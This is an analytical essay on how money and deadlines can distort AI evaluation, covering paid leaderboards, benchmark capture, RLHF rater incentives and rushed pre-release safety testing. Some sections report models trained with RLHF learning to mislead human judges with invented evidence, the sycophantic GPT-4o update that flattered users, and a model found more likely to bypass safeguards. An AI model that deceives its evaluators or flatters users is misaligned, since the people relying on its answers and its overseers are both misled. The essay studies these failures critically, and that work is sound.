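The experiment doesn't show which judge was biased. Claude may have favoured the Claude-trained model over an equally good one, or that model may have been better and GPT-4o underrated it. Bansal and Maini calculate a separate "self-bias" for each judge, 26% for GPT-4o and 21% for Claude, but both figures are the same 93-vote difference divided by different totals. A third judge with no connection to either model would have helped show which explanation was right.

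AI judges may also favour their own style more than human experts would. People who work for a data company have different tastes, and many work for more than one such company. So the size of the effect in real companies is unknown, though the mechanism is plausible and doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

The financial reason is harder to test but could be strong. The Next Web put the annualised revenue of Mercor, another company that supplies human experts for AI training, at over $1 billion in 2026, about ten times Arena's. A company that earns that much from data could lose far more by angering a data customer than it could earn from a leaderboard. Scale is also partly owned by a developer, Meta, which invested in it in June 2025.

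Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model* compares Arena favourably with data companies that also publish rankings. Arena's paid product depends on the same votes and credibility as its public ranking, so a loss of trust would damage both. A data company could lose its reputation for rankings and still sell data.

### Influence over what a test measures

A developer can also benefit from a benchmark by shaping its contents, with every answer marked correctly. Esposito and Zhang call this capture. In their model, each question in a benchmark has a weight, and a developer can push up the weights of the questions that suit it:

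new weight = original weight + λ × ℓ × f

Here ℓ is the effort the developer puts into influencing the benchmark's designers, λ is how easily they are influenced, and f is 1 for questions that favour the developer and 0 for the rest.

Influencing a benchmark takes resources, so a developer stops when the gain from a little more effort no longer justifies the resources it takes. That gain is the value of each extra point multiplied by the number of points the effort adds. Esposito and Zhang conclude that developers will try harder to influence a benchmark when more depends on the scores and when the benchmark is easier to influence.

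A simple version with numbers shows that the two causes aren't equally important. Let one extra point be worth v to the developer, let each unit of effort raise the score by λ points, and let effort ℓ cost ℓ²/2. The developer's net gain is

vλℓ − ℓ²/2,

which is largest when ℓ = vλ. The score then rises by λ × ℓ, or vλ². Halving the stakes halves the inflation, but halving λ cuts it to a quarter, because the developer makes less effort and each unit of effort also achieves less. The exact ratio depends on the cost curve, but making a benchmark harder to influence should help in both ways under any ordinary one. It is also more practical, since nobody running a benchmark can make investors care less about the result.

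The weights are often one or zero, because a question is either in the benchmark or not. Capture can mean deciding which subjects to include, which failures to leave out, and when to retire a test. A company that pays for a mathematics benchmark influences which skills get a well-funded test before anyone writes a question. OpenAI might have wanted FrontierMath because its models were improving at mathematics, because the field lacked a hard test, or both. Nothing in Epoch's account suggests that OpenAI chose the problems.

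Esposito and Zhang argue for the capture proposition by reasoning and do not measure influence. Their data concern a separate claim, that experts who can write very hard test questions are scarce and expensive. The data come from micro1, which recruits such experts for AI work and would benefit if clients believed that claim.

### When a good name is enough

The best defence of paid evaluators is that their reputation is worth more to them than any customer. A ranking that developers could buy would be useless to the public, so no developer would want to buy it. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M* (2026), a summary of a January 2026 interview, applies this argument to Arena, saying that selling first place, even for $100 million or more, would destroy the reason anyone looks at the ranking.

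Much of what Arena sells also gives it a reason to be accurate. A developer that pays for a private report on its model's weaknesses wants to know what they are, so a flattering report would be a waste of money. Arena's customers compete with each other, so favouring one would harm the others, who have the expertise to notice. Cohere's suspicions about Arena, for example, led to *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Credit rating agencies have long defended being paid by the companies they rate in the same way, by arguing that they need to protect their reputations.

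In the earlier model of silence, an evaluator gains by staying silent when the benefit it would lose and the cost of correction (G + C) together exceed the expected loss from exposure (p × L). For an outright bribe of $100 million, G is $100 million and C is close to zero. If exposure would wipe out Arena's entire $3.1 billion value, then as a rough estimate, Arena would gain from the bribe only if the chance of exposure (p) were below about 3%. Several employees would probably have to know about the bribe, which would push the chance above that, so the reputation argument holds in this case.

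The threat of exposure is a weaker deterrent when the score belongs to an ordinary customer. Suppose one developer provides a tenth of Arena's revenue, or $10 million a year, correcting its score would cost $1 million, and exposure would cost Arena $1 billion. Silence seems profitable only if p, the chance of exposure, is below 11/1,000, or about 1%. But this compares one year's sales with a loss in the value of the whole company. Investors value Arena at about 31 times its annualised revenue. If losing the customer lowered the valuation in proportion, G, the gain from keeping the customer, would be $310 million and the cut-off would be about 31%. An evaluator growing this fast has a lot to lose from a slow quarter as well as from a scandal.

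The billion-dollar loss is also doubtful when the fault is less blatant than a bribe. An evaluator makes many small decisions, such as how often to show a model, which votes to discard as suspicious, and when to retire a test, and it can give a respectable reason for each. If exposure of a self-serving choice would cost Arena only $20 million, its cut-off would be above 100% at the higher value of G, so Arena would profit from staying silent even if exposure were certain.

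Experience so far suggests that evaluators can still raise money after a controversy. Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* in April 2025, the same month that Meta's Maverick entry embarrassed Arena. Arena raised $100 million in May, and its valuation has since risen fivefold. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $8.5 million a few months after the FrontierMath complaints and $22.7 million in October 2026. This may be fair, since neither evaluator had taken money to change a score and each promised to do better. But neither case shows that losing trust ruins an evaluator.

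Concern for reputation constrains an evaluator most when dissatisfied users can go elsewhere. Arena's only direct competitor, Yupp, closed in March 2026, according to The Next Web. Developers can still buy private tests from other companies, but readers who stop trusting Arena have no other large public ranking of the same kind.

### Has a payment ever changed a score?

None of these cases shows that payment has inflated scores. Arena's customers help pay for the leaderboard, and its rules did help large developers. But the private testing and the Maverick affair both happened before Arena had a paid service, so fees can't explain either. Arena's need for popular new models might explain them, since visitors come to try those models and only developers can supply them.

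The proven failure with FrontierMath is late disclosure. OpenAI had an opportunity to inflate its scores, and Epoch had a reason to avoid upsetting OpenAI, but there is no sign that Epoch altered or withheld a result. The evidence about Scale AI consists of a conflict of interest and a simulation that used two other companies' models.

Arena's paid service has a known starting date, so researchers could look for an effect of payment on ratings. They could check whether developers that became customers after September 2025 saw their ratings rise relative to their results on tests that Arena doesn't run, and whether the same happened to developers that never paid. A gap between the two groups that opened soon after the first payment would be suspicious. It could still come from customers making good use of what they bought, so the researchers would also need the votes and sampling records to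 check whether Arena had treated customers' models differently. They would first need a list of who pays Arena and since when.

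## Paid raters and the preference data they produce

Developers also pay, usually through a data company, for the human judgments that train and test their models. Most raters gain nothing when a model scores well, and some never learn whose model they are judging. But they need the data company to accept their work quickly. That is enough to inflate scores, because raters in a hurry can most easily approve answers that look right.

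### From one choice to a trained model

In 2023, Google's contractors had to judge its Bard chatbot's advice on lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Their instructions included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check", according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

The rater reads the instructions, compares the answers and picks one. A reviewer may check the choice, or the vendor may compare it with other raters' choices. The developer then collects thousands of these choices and trains a reward model on them. The reward model gives every answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry formula that Arena applies to its volunteers' votes, except that here it scores individual answers instead of models.

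Finally, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the main model to score higher. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nobody reads most of the new answers, so a bias the reward model learned from raters can affect answers to questions no rater saw.

The developer pays the vendor an agreed price per task or project, and the vendor pays the raters out of that money, as the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) explains. The vendor keeps the difference, so it gains from cheap, fast work as long as the developer accepts it.

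A shortcut shared by many raters can do more harm than random clicking. Suppose 80% of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B. If half of the raters click at random instead, A still gets 65% of the choices, and the reward model still learns to score it higher. But if that half always picks the longer answer, and B is longer, A gets only 40% and the reward model learns to score B higher. In Esposito and Zhang's notation, random clicking adds to the noise, ε, and a shared shortcut adds to the steady bias, ξ.

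In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, one rater told Cox (2026) that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. They weren't sure it made much difference with hundreds of other people rating too. It probably didn't, but hundreds of honest raters who are in a hurry and all take the same shortcut are a bigger problem.

### When careful work costs the rater money

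Many raters earn a fixed sum per judgment, which is called piece pay. Let m be the chance that someone checks a judgment, F the penalty for a wrong one, and d the drop in the rater's error rate from working carefully. Care pays off only if

m × F × d > pay lost to the extra time.

A rater who earns 50 cents per judgment and spends two minutes on each makes $15 an hour, the median wage in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity. If careful work takes six minutes per judgment and cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%, the rater could use the extra four minutes to make two more judgments and earn another $1. If the vendor checks 5% of judgments, care prevents one detected error per 100 judgments on average (0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01), so the penalty for a detected error must exceed $100 to make up for the lost income. If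 the vendor only withholds the 50 cents, care saves the rater an average of half a cent per judgment.

A ban could easily cost a rater more than $100, but a vendor can't ban people for a single error. In the survey's median week of 29 paid hours, the careful rater would make 290 judgments. Reviewers checking 5% of them would look at 14 or 15 and find one or two mistakes. The hurried rater would make 870 judgments, and reviewers would find about 13 mistakes in 43 or 44 checks. So even at that rate of checking, a vendor that keeps a record for each rater could tell the two apart within a week or two. But it might not want to remove someone who delivers three times as many billable judgments.

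A ban is also a weak threat if the rater can come back or the work is about to end anyway. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found online groups where people bought and sold accounts for AI training platforms. In 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a writer hired through Mercor says her project stopped without warning two days after she started.

Vendors face the same calculation with their own customers. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), another article from 虎嗅网, follows an order for 100,000 legal, medical and programming questions with answers. The developer budgeted 50 yuan per item. The main contractor passed the work on at 30 yuan and a subcontractor at 12 to 15, and the students who did it got 1.5 to 3 yuan, at most 6% of the original price. Developers usually check only 3% to 5% of a delivery, so vendors perfected the first 5% and filled in the rest with scripts. The article credits these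 details to another outlet and names none of the companies.

That trick works only if the developer checks the start of the delivery. If it chose 100 items at random, about 95 would come from the scripted part. The developer could have checked far fewer items and still caught the vendor, if its reviewers could recognise scripted filler.

Sometimes raters rush because the vendor gives them too little time. More than half of the surveyed workers who had a time allowance for each task said it was often too short for accurate work. The survey's sponsors campaign for better working conditions, so its sample may lean towards unhappy workers. But where the complaint is true, fining raters for mistakes won't prevent those caused by lack of time.

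### Why agreement is a poor answer key

A vendor can check raters' judgments by mixing in test questions with known answers, but these take work to write, and many comparisons have no agreed answer. Comparing each rater with the majority takes less work.

Now suppose our rater looks up the lisinopril dose and finds that answer B is wrong, although it reads better. The rater expects 70% of other raters to choose B. If the vendor compares each choice with the majority of five other raters, that majority will favour B about 84% of the time. The rater took extra time to find the right answer and will probably lose money by giving it. Adding more raters to the comparison makes this worse, because the majority becomes even more likely to choose B.

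Developers have differed on whether to filter raters by agreement. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI's researchers did so in their 2022 work on RLHF, while Anthropic's researchers only banned a few people whose work was very poor. They hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

A vendor can also look for raters who contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from two datasets. This flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They also found that the inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions, so they would not cancel out in a larger sample.

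*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing people answers from two models, one of which is known to be better. Someone who often prefers the weaker model's answers is probably a poor judge. This check needs no answer key, but if the better model also writes more smoothly, a person who judges only by style will pass it.

### Agreement, length and confidence

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied which features of answers raters preferred in Anthropic's public preference data. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features, and it predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on pairs not used to fit it. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about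 six percentage points. Agreeing with the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though raters also favoured truthful answers.

In theory, RLHF can turn a small preference like this into a strong habit. Suppose agreeing with the user raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model gives agreement an extra reward of b = ln(56/44), or about 0.24. If training runs to its theoretical optimum, it multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by

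e^(b/β),

where β is a setting that keeps the model close to its starting point. With β at 0.1, the odds go from even to about 11 to 1. Real training usually stops short of this optimum, and the reward for truthful answers may pull the other way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses a similar argument to suggest that poor working conditions could affect a model by shifting raters' judgments, but it does not measure whether they do.

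The measured effect on Anthropic's Claude 2 was mixed. Some kinds of sycophancy (seeking approval in unwanted ways) increased during reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether raters would choose a correction over a well-written falsehood. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowd workers two replies to each, one that agreed convincingly with the mistake and one that corrected it and explained why. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably on harder topics. The misconceptions belonged to an imaginary user, so the agreeing replies didn't flatter the workers themselves. The workers also had no internet access, so they may not have known which reply was right. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the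 time on the hardest misconceptions.

Newer work makes the link between raters and sycophancy look weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three sets of preference data, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and accounts for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often occurred where agreement was appropriate and raters were right to reward it. Sycophancy also became notorious after OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Cox reported that by 2026 OpenAI's contractors were checking ChatGPT's answers for it.

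Raters also seem to reward length and confidence. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive or wordy. It also cites a study in which a model trained on votes from a question-and-answer website wrote longer answers of lower quality.

Wen and colleagues then tested what happens when a model trains against such judgments. They used one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of arguments about the passages and the other on Arena votes. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

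The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Judges' error rate before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
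| Reading, Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training the models raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely improved the models' accuracy. In the first reading experiment, the judges were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained models learned to invent more convincing evidence and argue more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but still passed the judges' own quick tests.

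The models were small, and the programming reward was crude by design. But nobody had instructed or deliberately trained the models to deceive, and models trained on the true answers misled people far less often. A developer that relied on the judges' approval would have reported an improvement that was mostly false.

### Raters who let AI do the work

A rater who wants to save time can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. Cox obtained internal documents banning this on OpenAI projects, some of which had more than 10,000 contractors. Two of his sources said people had lost work for using AI, and one contractor said "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it removes anyone it confirms has done it.

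The available percentages for AI use by crowd workers come from writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models to produce text, and a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on the research platform Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. In the paper's own survey, 44 of the 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers had noticed AI use. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers often miss it. The survey figures are shares of researchers, so they don't show how many workers used AI.

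The share of raters who use AI to choose between two answers could be higher or lower, but this use is harder to detect. Researchers often identify AI-written text by its style, and clicking "A" produces no text to examine. Unusual speed is still a clue, but a rater can wait a few minutes before clicking. OpenAI's contractors who review other people's work also look for AI-style punctuation and repeated words, which helps only if the rater has to write a comment.

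A chatbot might even do the job better than the paid rater who uses it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models matched human coders' labels for texts more often than 165 US crowd workers did. But a developer that wanted a chatbot's opinion could get it directly for much less money. The developer may also train its model on the chatbot's preferences while believing they are human. If many raters use the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes and still look reliable when their ratings are checked for agreement.

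The best-documented failure at a vendor, which involved several of these problems, occurred in "Bulba Experts", a programme Scale AI ran to train Google's AI. According to internal documents obtained by Inc. magazine and summarised by Landymore in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors said that nobody verified the degrees that some projects required, that many spammers still got paid, and that some who were caught returned by disguising their location.

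Scale called the story inaccurate and said it had removed spam before anything reached customers. It was tracking the problem. Spreadsheets it left publicly accessible labelled individual contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. Neither set of documents shows how much bad data reached Google.

### Paying for informative agreement

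Economists have proposed peer prediction as a better way to check raters when there is no answer key. It pays raters for agreeing with each other, but only when their agreement carries information about the question. Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh published a simple version in 2013.

Two raters judge one question in common, and each also judges a question that the other doesn't see. The payment to each is

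S − D,

where S is 1 if they agree on the shared question and 0 if they don't, and D is 1 if their answers to the two separate questions happen to match and 0 if they don't. Subtracting D removes the reward for agreement that has nothing to do with the question.

For example, suppose the better answer and the longer answer each appear on the left half the time, and the raters make their mistakes independently.

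| What both raters do | Agree on the same question | Agree on different questions | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully, 90% accurate | 82% | 50% | 0.32 |
| Rush, 70% accurate | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always choose the left-hand answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Two raters who always click on the left would score perfectly on an agreement check, but here they earn nothing. Careful raters earn four times as much per judgment as hurried ones.

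The last row shows where the scheme fails. Two raters who always choose the longer answer earn more than two careful ones, because length varies from question to question and both can see it. Two raters who ask the same chatbot also earn more. The scheme works if raters' mistakes are independent, but shared mistakes do the most damage to a reward model.

It also doesn't remove the reward for speed. A hurried rater whose partner is careful averages 0.16 per judgment, half what a careful one gets. But if the hurried rater makes 30 judgments an hour and the careful one makes 10, the hurried rater still earns 50% more. A vendor could fix this by capping the number of judgments, or by paying an hourly wage with a bonus for a high average score.

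### More checks, paid time or experts

At 50 cents a judgment, a careful rater in the earlier example earns $5 an hour. No checks can make that attractive to someone who could earn $15 elsewhere. Careful work takes three times as long as hurried work, so it costs three times as much.

Paying $1.50 per judgment would bring the careful rater back to $15 an hour, but the hurried one would then make $45. The extra four minutes would cost $3 in lost pay, so the penalty would have to exceed $300. That is still 200 times the pay for one judgment, so the higher rate would not make care any more worthwhile.

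Raters paid by the hour don't lose money by being careful. But hourly pay gives them no reason to use the time well, and someone who lets a chatbot do the work still gets paid for the whole hour. Mercor required the writer in 凤凰网's article to install monitoring software, and other workers reviewed her work. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) describes paying people a daily salary to complete office tasks for a benchmark. The fastest quarter of those who met the quality standard got 1.5 times the base salary for the day. A worker whose first attempt failed the quality check scored zero for that task, even after correcting it, which discouraged rushing for the bonus.

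Random checks work well alongside hourly pay because the rater no longer loses money by taking care, so a modest penalty is enough. Developers can also check a vendor's data by training a model with and without it. Some Chinese developers have started doing this and blacklisting vendors whose data doesn't help, according to 虎嗅网. But one developer may praise a batch that another finds useless. A developer that judges the data by benchmark scores may also reward a vendor for supplying data that resembles the test questions.

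None of this helps a rater who can't tell which answer is right. Working carefully prevents none of this rater's errors, so d is zero in the inequality for piece pay, and no penalty is large enough to make care worthwhile. The judges in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they used the full three minutes. The programming judges worked slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's. Despite the incentives and their effort, the judges became less accurate. A bigger bonus probably wouldn't have helped them, though more time might have.

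Raters often lack the skills their work requires. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 87% of workers said they were regularly given tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* relays a Guardian report that Google raters without special expertise had to check answers on subjects such as astrophysics and chemotherapy for bladder cancer. Google replied that raters' feedback helps it measure how well its systems are working. If so, unqualified raters could make those measurements wrong even if no model were trained on their choices.

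Paying expert rates can solve this problem because it attracts different people. Recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In Esposito and Zhang's data from micro1, experts earned about 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and 35–50% more for the hardest tasks and rarest credentials. At $400 an hour, a six-minute judgment costs $40, compared with $1.50 for a careful rater on $15 an hour, so developers have good reason to save experts for questions that ordinary raters can't judge.

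A developer could find those questions by giving ordinary raters some comparisons with known answers, then repeating the exercise with more time and a bonus for accuracy. Errors that fall came from a lack of time or of a reason to be careful, while errors that persist probably come from a lack of knowledge. The developer would need to repeat the test with answers from its newest model, since raters who could spot the old model's mistakes may miss those of a model that has since been trained on their ratings.

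## Release deadlines and the tests a company runs on itself

The developer runs most of the tests reported in its system card and decides whether the results are good enough to release the model. By then it has often chosen a launch date, and acting on a bad result may mean missing that date.

### How a result reaches the release decision

After withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, OpenAI described how it tested new versions in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It first ran a new version through fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also talked to it, which the company informally called "vibe checks". After safety tests, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company looked at their ratings and how they used it.

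Only some of these results could stop a launch. The safety tests that could do so mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (stating invented facts), but mainly to track its progress. It further tested its most capable models for severe risks such as cyberattacks. An internal Safety Advisory Group received those results and advised the company's leaders.

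Even a firm rule can be disputed when the company that wrote it also interprets it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that safety experts accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk, and the experts said this required safeguards against a misaligned model, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI disputed that its framework required them in that case.

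Developers also make a decision before public release, when they let their own staff use a new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on the review that comes before this internal use.

### What a fixed date does to the tests

Suppose a new model will earn $1 million a day, and the day before launch a tester gets a strange result that would take five days to investigate. The result has a 10% chance of reflecting a real problem that would cost the company $30 million after release. Delaying the launch to investigate would lose $5 million in revenue and save $3 million on average, so the company launches. A week earlier, the same investigation would have taken some staff time but would not have delayed the launch.

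Staff who are short of time may also question only the results that could delay the release. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time. If staff rerun the test whenever the model fails, in case the setup was faulty, and accept the second result, the chance of a wrong pass rises to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. This happens even if staff conduct every run honestly, because they repeat the test only after a failure.

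A short testing period also leaves time for fewer attempts. If a model fails in a share r of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is

(1 − r)^n.

A failure that occurs 1% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of not appearing in 100 trials. With only 10 trials, the chance is about 90%.

| How often the model fails | Chance of missing it in 10 trials | In 100 trials | In 300 trials | In 1,000 trials |
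|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |

A 1% failure rate may sound tolerable, but a model that has a million conversations a day would fail 10,000 times a day.

The table is optimistic for most real tests, because running one prompt ten times is less likely to reveal a problem than running ten different prompts. Suppose one prompt in a hundred makes the model fail every time, and the others never do. A tester who runs 10 prompts 10 times each has done 100 trials but has a 90% chance of missing the problem.

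On a test of dangerous abilities, a "failure" in the table means that the model succeeded at the task. If a model can break into a computer system in 5% of its attempts, a tester who allows 10 attempts will miss this ability 60% of the time. A real attacker can keep trying. The tester also needs time to improve the prompts and tools, because a model that does well with a good setup may score zero with a poor one, however many times the test is repeated.

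Developers can give testers more time by handing over an earlier version of a model, but the results may not apply to the version they release. METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 on September 23, using an early snapshot, and the system card containing METR's summary came out 47 days later, on November 9. By then METR had finished a much deeper study of Anthropic's research, so the outside assessment in the system card was already out of date. To its credit, METR made this clear and referred readers of the summary to the newer study.

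### One week for GPT-4o

The best-documented case of rushed safety testing is the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported in July that OpenAI had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

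A member of the team responsible for the tests, also speaking anonymously, said a week was enough to complete them but conceded that the timing had been "squeezed". The team had held dry runs in the weeks before and had lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect limited time to analyse the results. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

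The team also had a fallback. In April its representative had agreed with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This kind of agreement makes it less expensive to investigate a problem. In the example above, if an older version could earn 80% as much as the new one, a five-day investigation would cost $1 million instead of $5 million, and the company would gain by investigating. But a week of testing still has to be long enough to find the problem.

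The story is strong evidence of pressure, since OpenAI's representative acknowledged it, but it contains no evidence of an inflated result. Nobody quoted in the story said the tests gave a wrong answer, and the employees had expected the model to pass.

OpenAI said it would allow more time in future. But in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting days to test its newest models, when they used to get several months. GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months. OpenAI replied that it had made its process more efficient, partly through automated tests, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. People who had worked on the tests also complained that the company sometimes ran them on earlier versions of a model than the one it released. OpenAI said the versions were basically identical.

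We can't tell from the reduction in time how much testing OpenAI lost, because more machines can run the same tests in less time. But part of the work over several months is noticing something odd and thinking of a new test for it, and more machines don't speed that up as much.

### The update that users liked

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI admitted that this raised safety concerns, including for users' mental health.

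OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably made the model more sycophantic.

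Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, the fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its release process didn't include a test for it.

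The company launched despite a few people's unease because its numbers were favourable and users had responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI's A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of their measures, and the company had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so a good result on that measure partly reflected the training. A longer test with more users would not have helped much, because it would have measured the same approval more precisely. The testers' unease was vague, but it came from people whose judgment the model had not been trained to please.

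By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. To limit the damage, it changed the system prompt that night, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, which a user posted to the company's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It published its fuller account on May 2.

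OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if A/B results were good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's impression. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a new version first. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations in future.

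OpenAI mentioned no deadline in either statement, so this case is poor evidence about launch dates. It shows that a company can have the warning and still prefer a measure of user satisfaction, even with no known deadline forcing the decision. OpenAI makes money from satisfied users, but it may also have sincerely believed that a few people's impressions shouldn't outweigh the reactions of actual users, which is a reasonable rule for most updates.

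### Launch first, report later

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published the model card, a short document about the model and its tests, about three weeks later. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. The public, including paying customers, was using the model in the meantime. Google defended the delay by saying that the release was experimental, but calling it that did not protect users from any problem an earlier report might have exposed.

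OpenAI went further that April and published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable). CyberScoop reported that the security company SplxAI tested the model and found it three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow misuse. SplxAI sells such tests, so it had a reason to find a problem. A report from OpenAI with comparable figures would have let readers check SplxAI's finding.

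Google may have finished all of its tests before the launch and published the report late only because writing it took three weeks. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened. A developer that writes its report after the launch also knows how the public has reacted, which could influence what it includes.

Large developers have since published some very long reports on launch day. In 2026 the longer delays were often in reporting on models that customers couldn't use. Anthropic's August report, which also covered unreleased models, assessed its models as of July 15 and came out about a month later. During that month, Anthropic's staff could have been using those models to build the next ones.

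### What outside reviewers found in 2026

METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 to assess it before its September release. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an employee. METR ran only a few tests itself and called the assessment preliminary. Ten days can be enough to notice inconsistencies in a company's figures, but it leaves little time to check how the company produced 212 scores.

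Anthropic also publishes risk reports that aren't tied to a launch, and METR has reviewed several of them. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. METR (2026) was more critical in a May review of the part of Anthropic's February report about AI automating research and development (R&D). It found that the evidence there did not adequately support the conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR then prepared an updated review to cover the corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

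Evaluators can easily make the mistake of counting a missing answer as a "no", whether or not they are in a hurry. When a company tests its own model for a dangerous ability, "no" is also the convenient answer.

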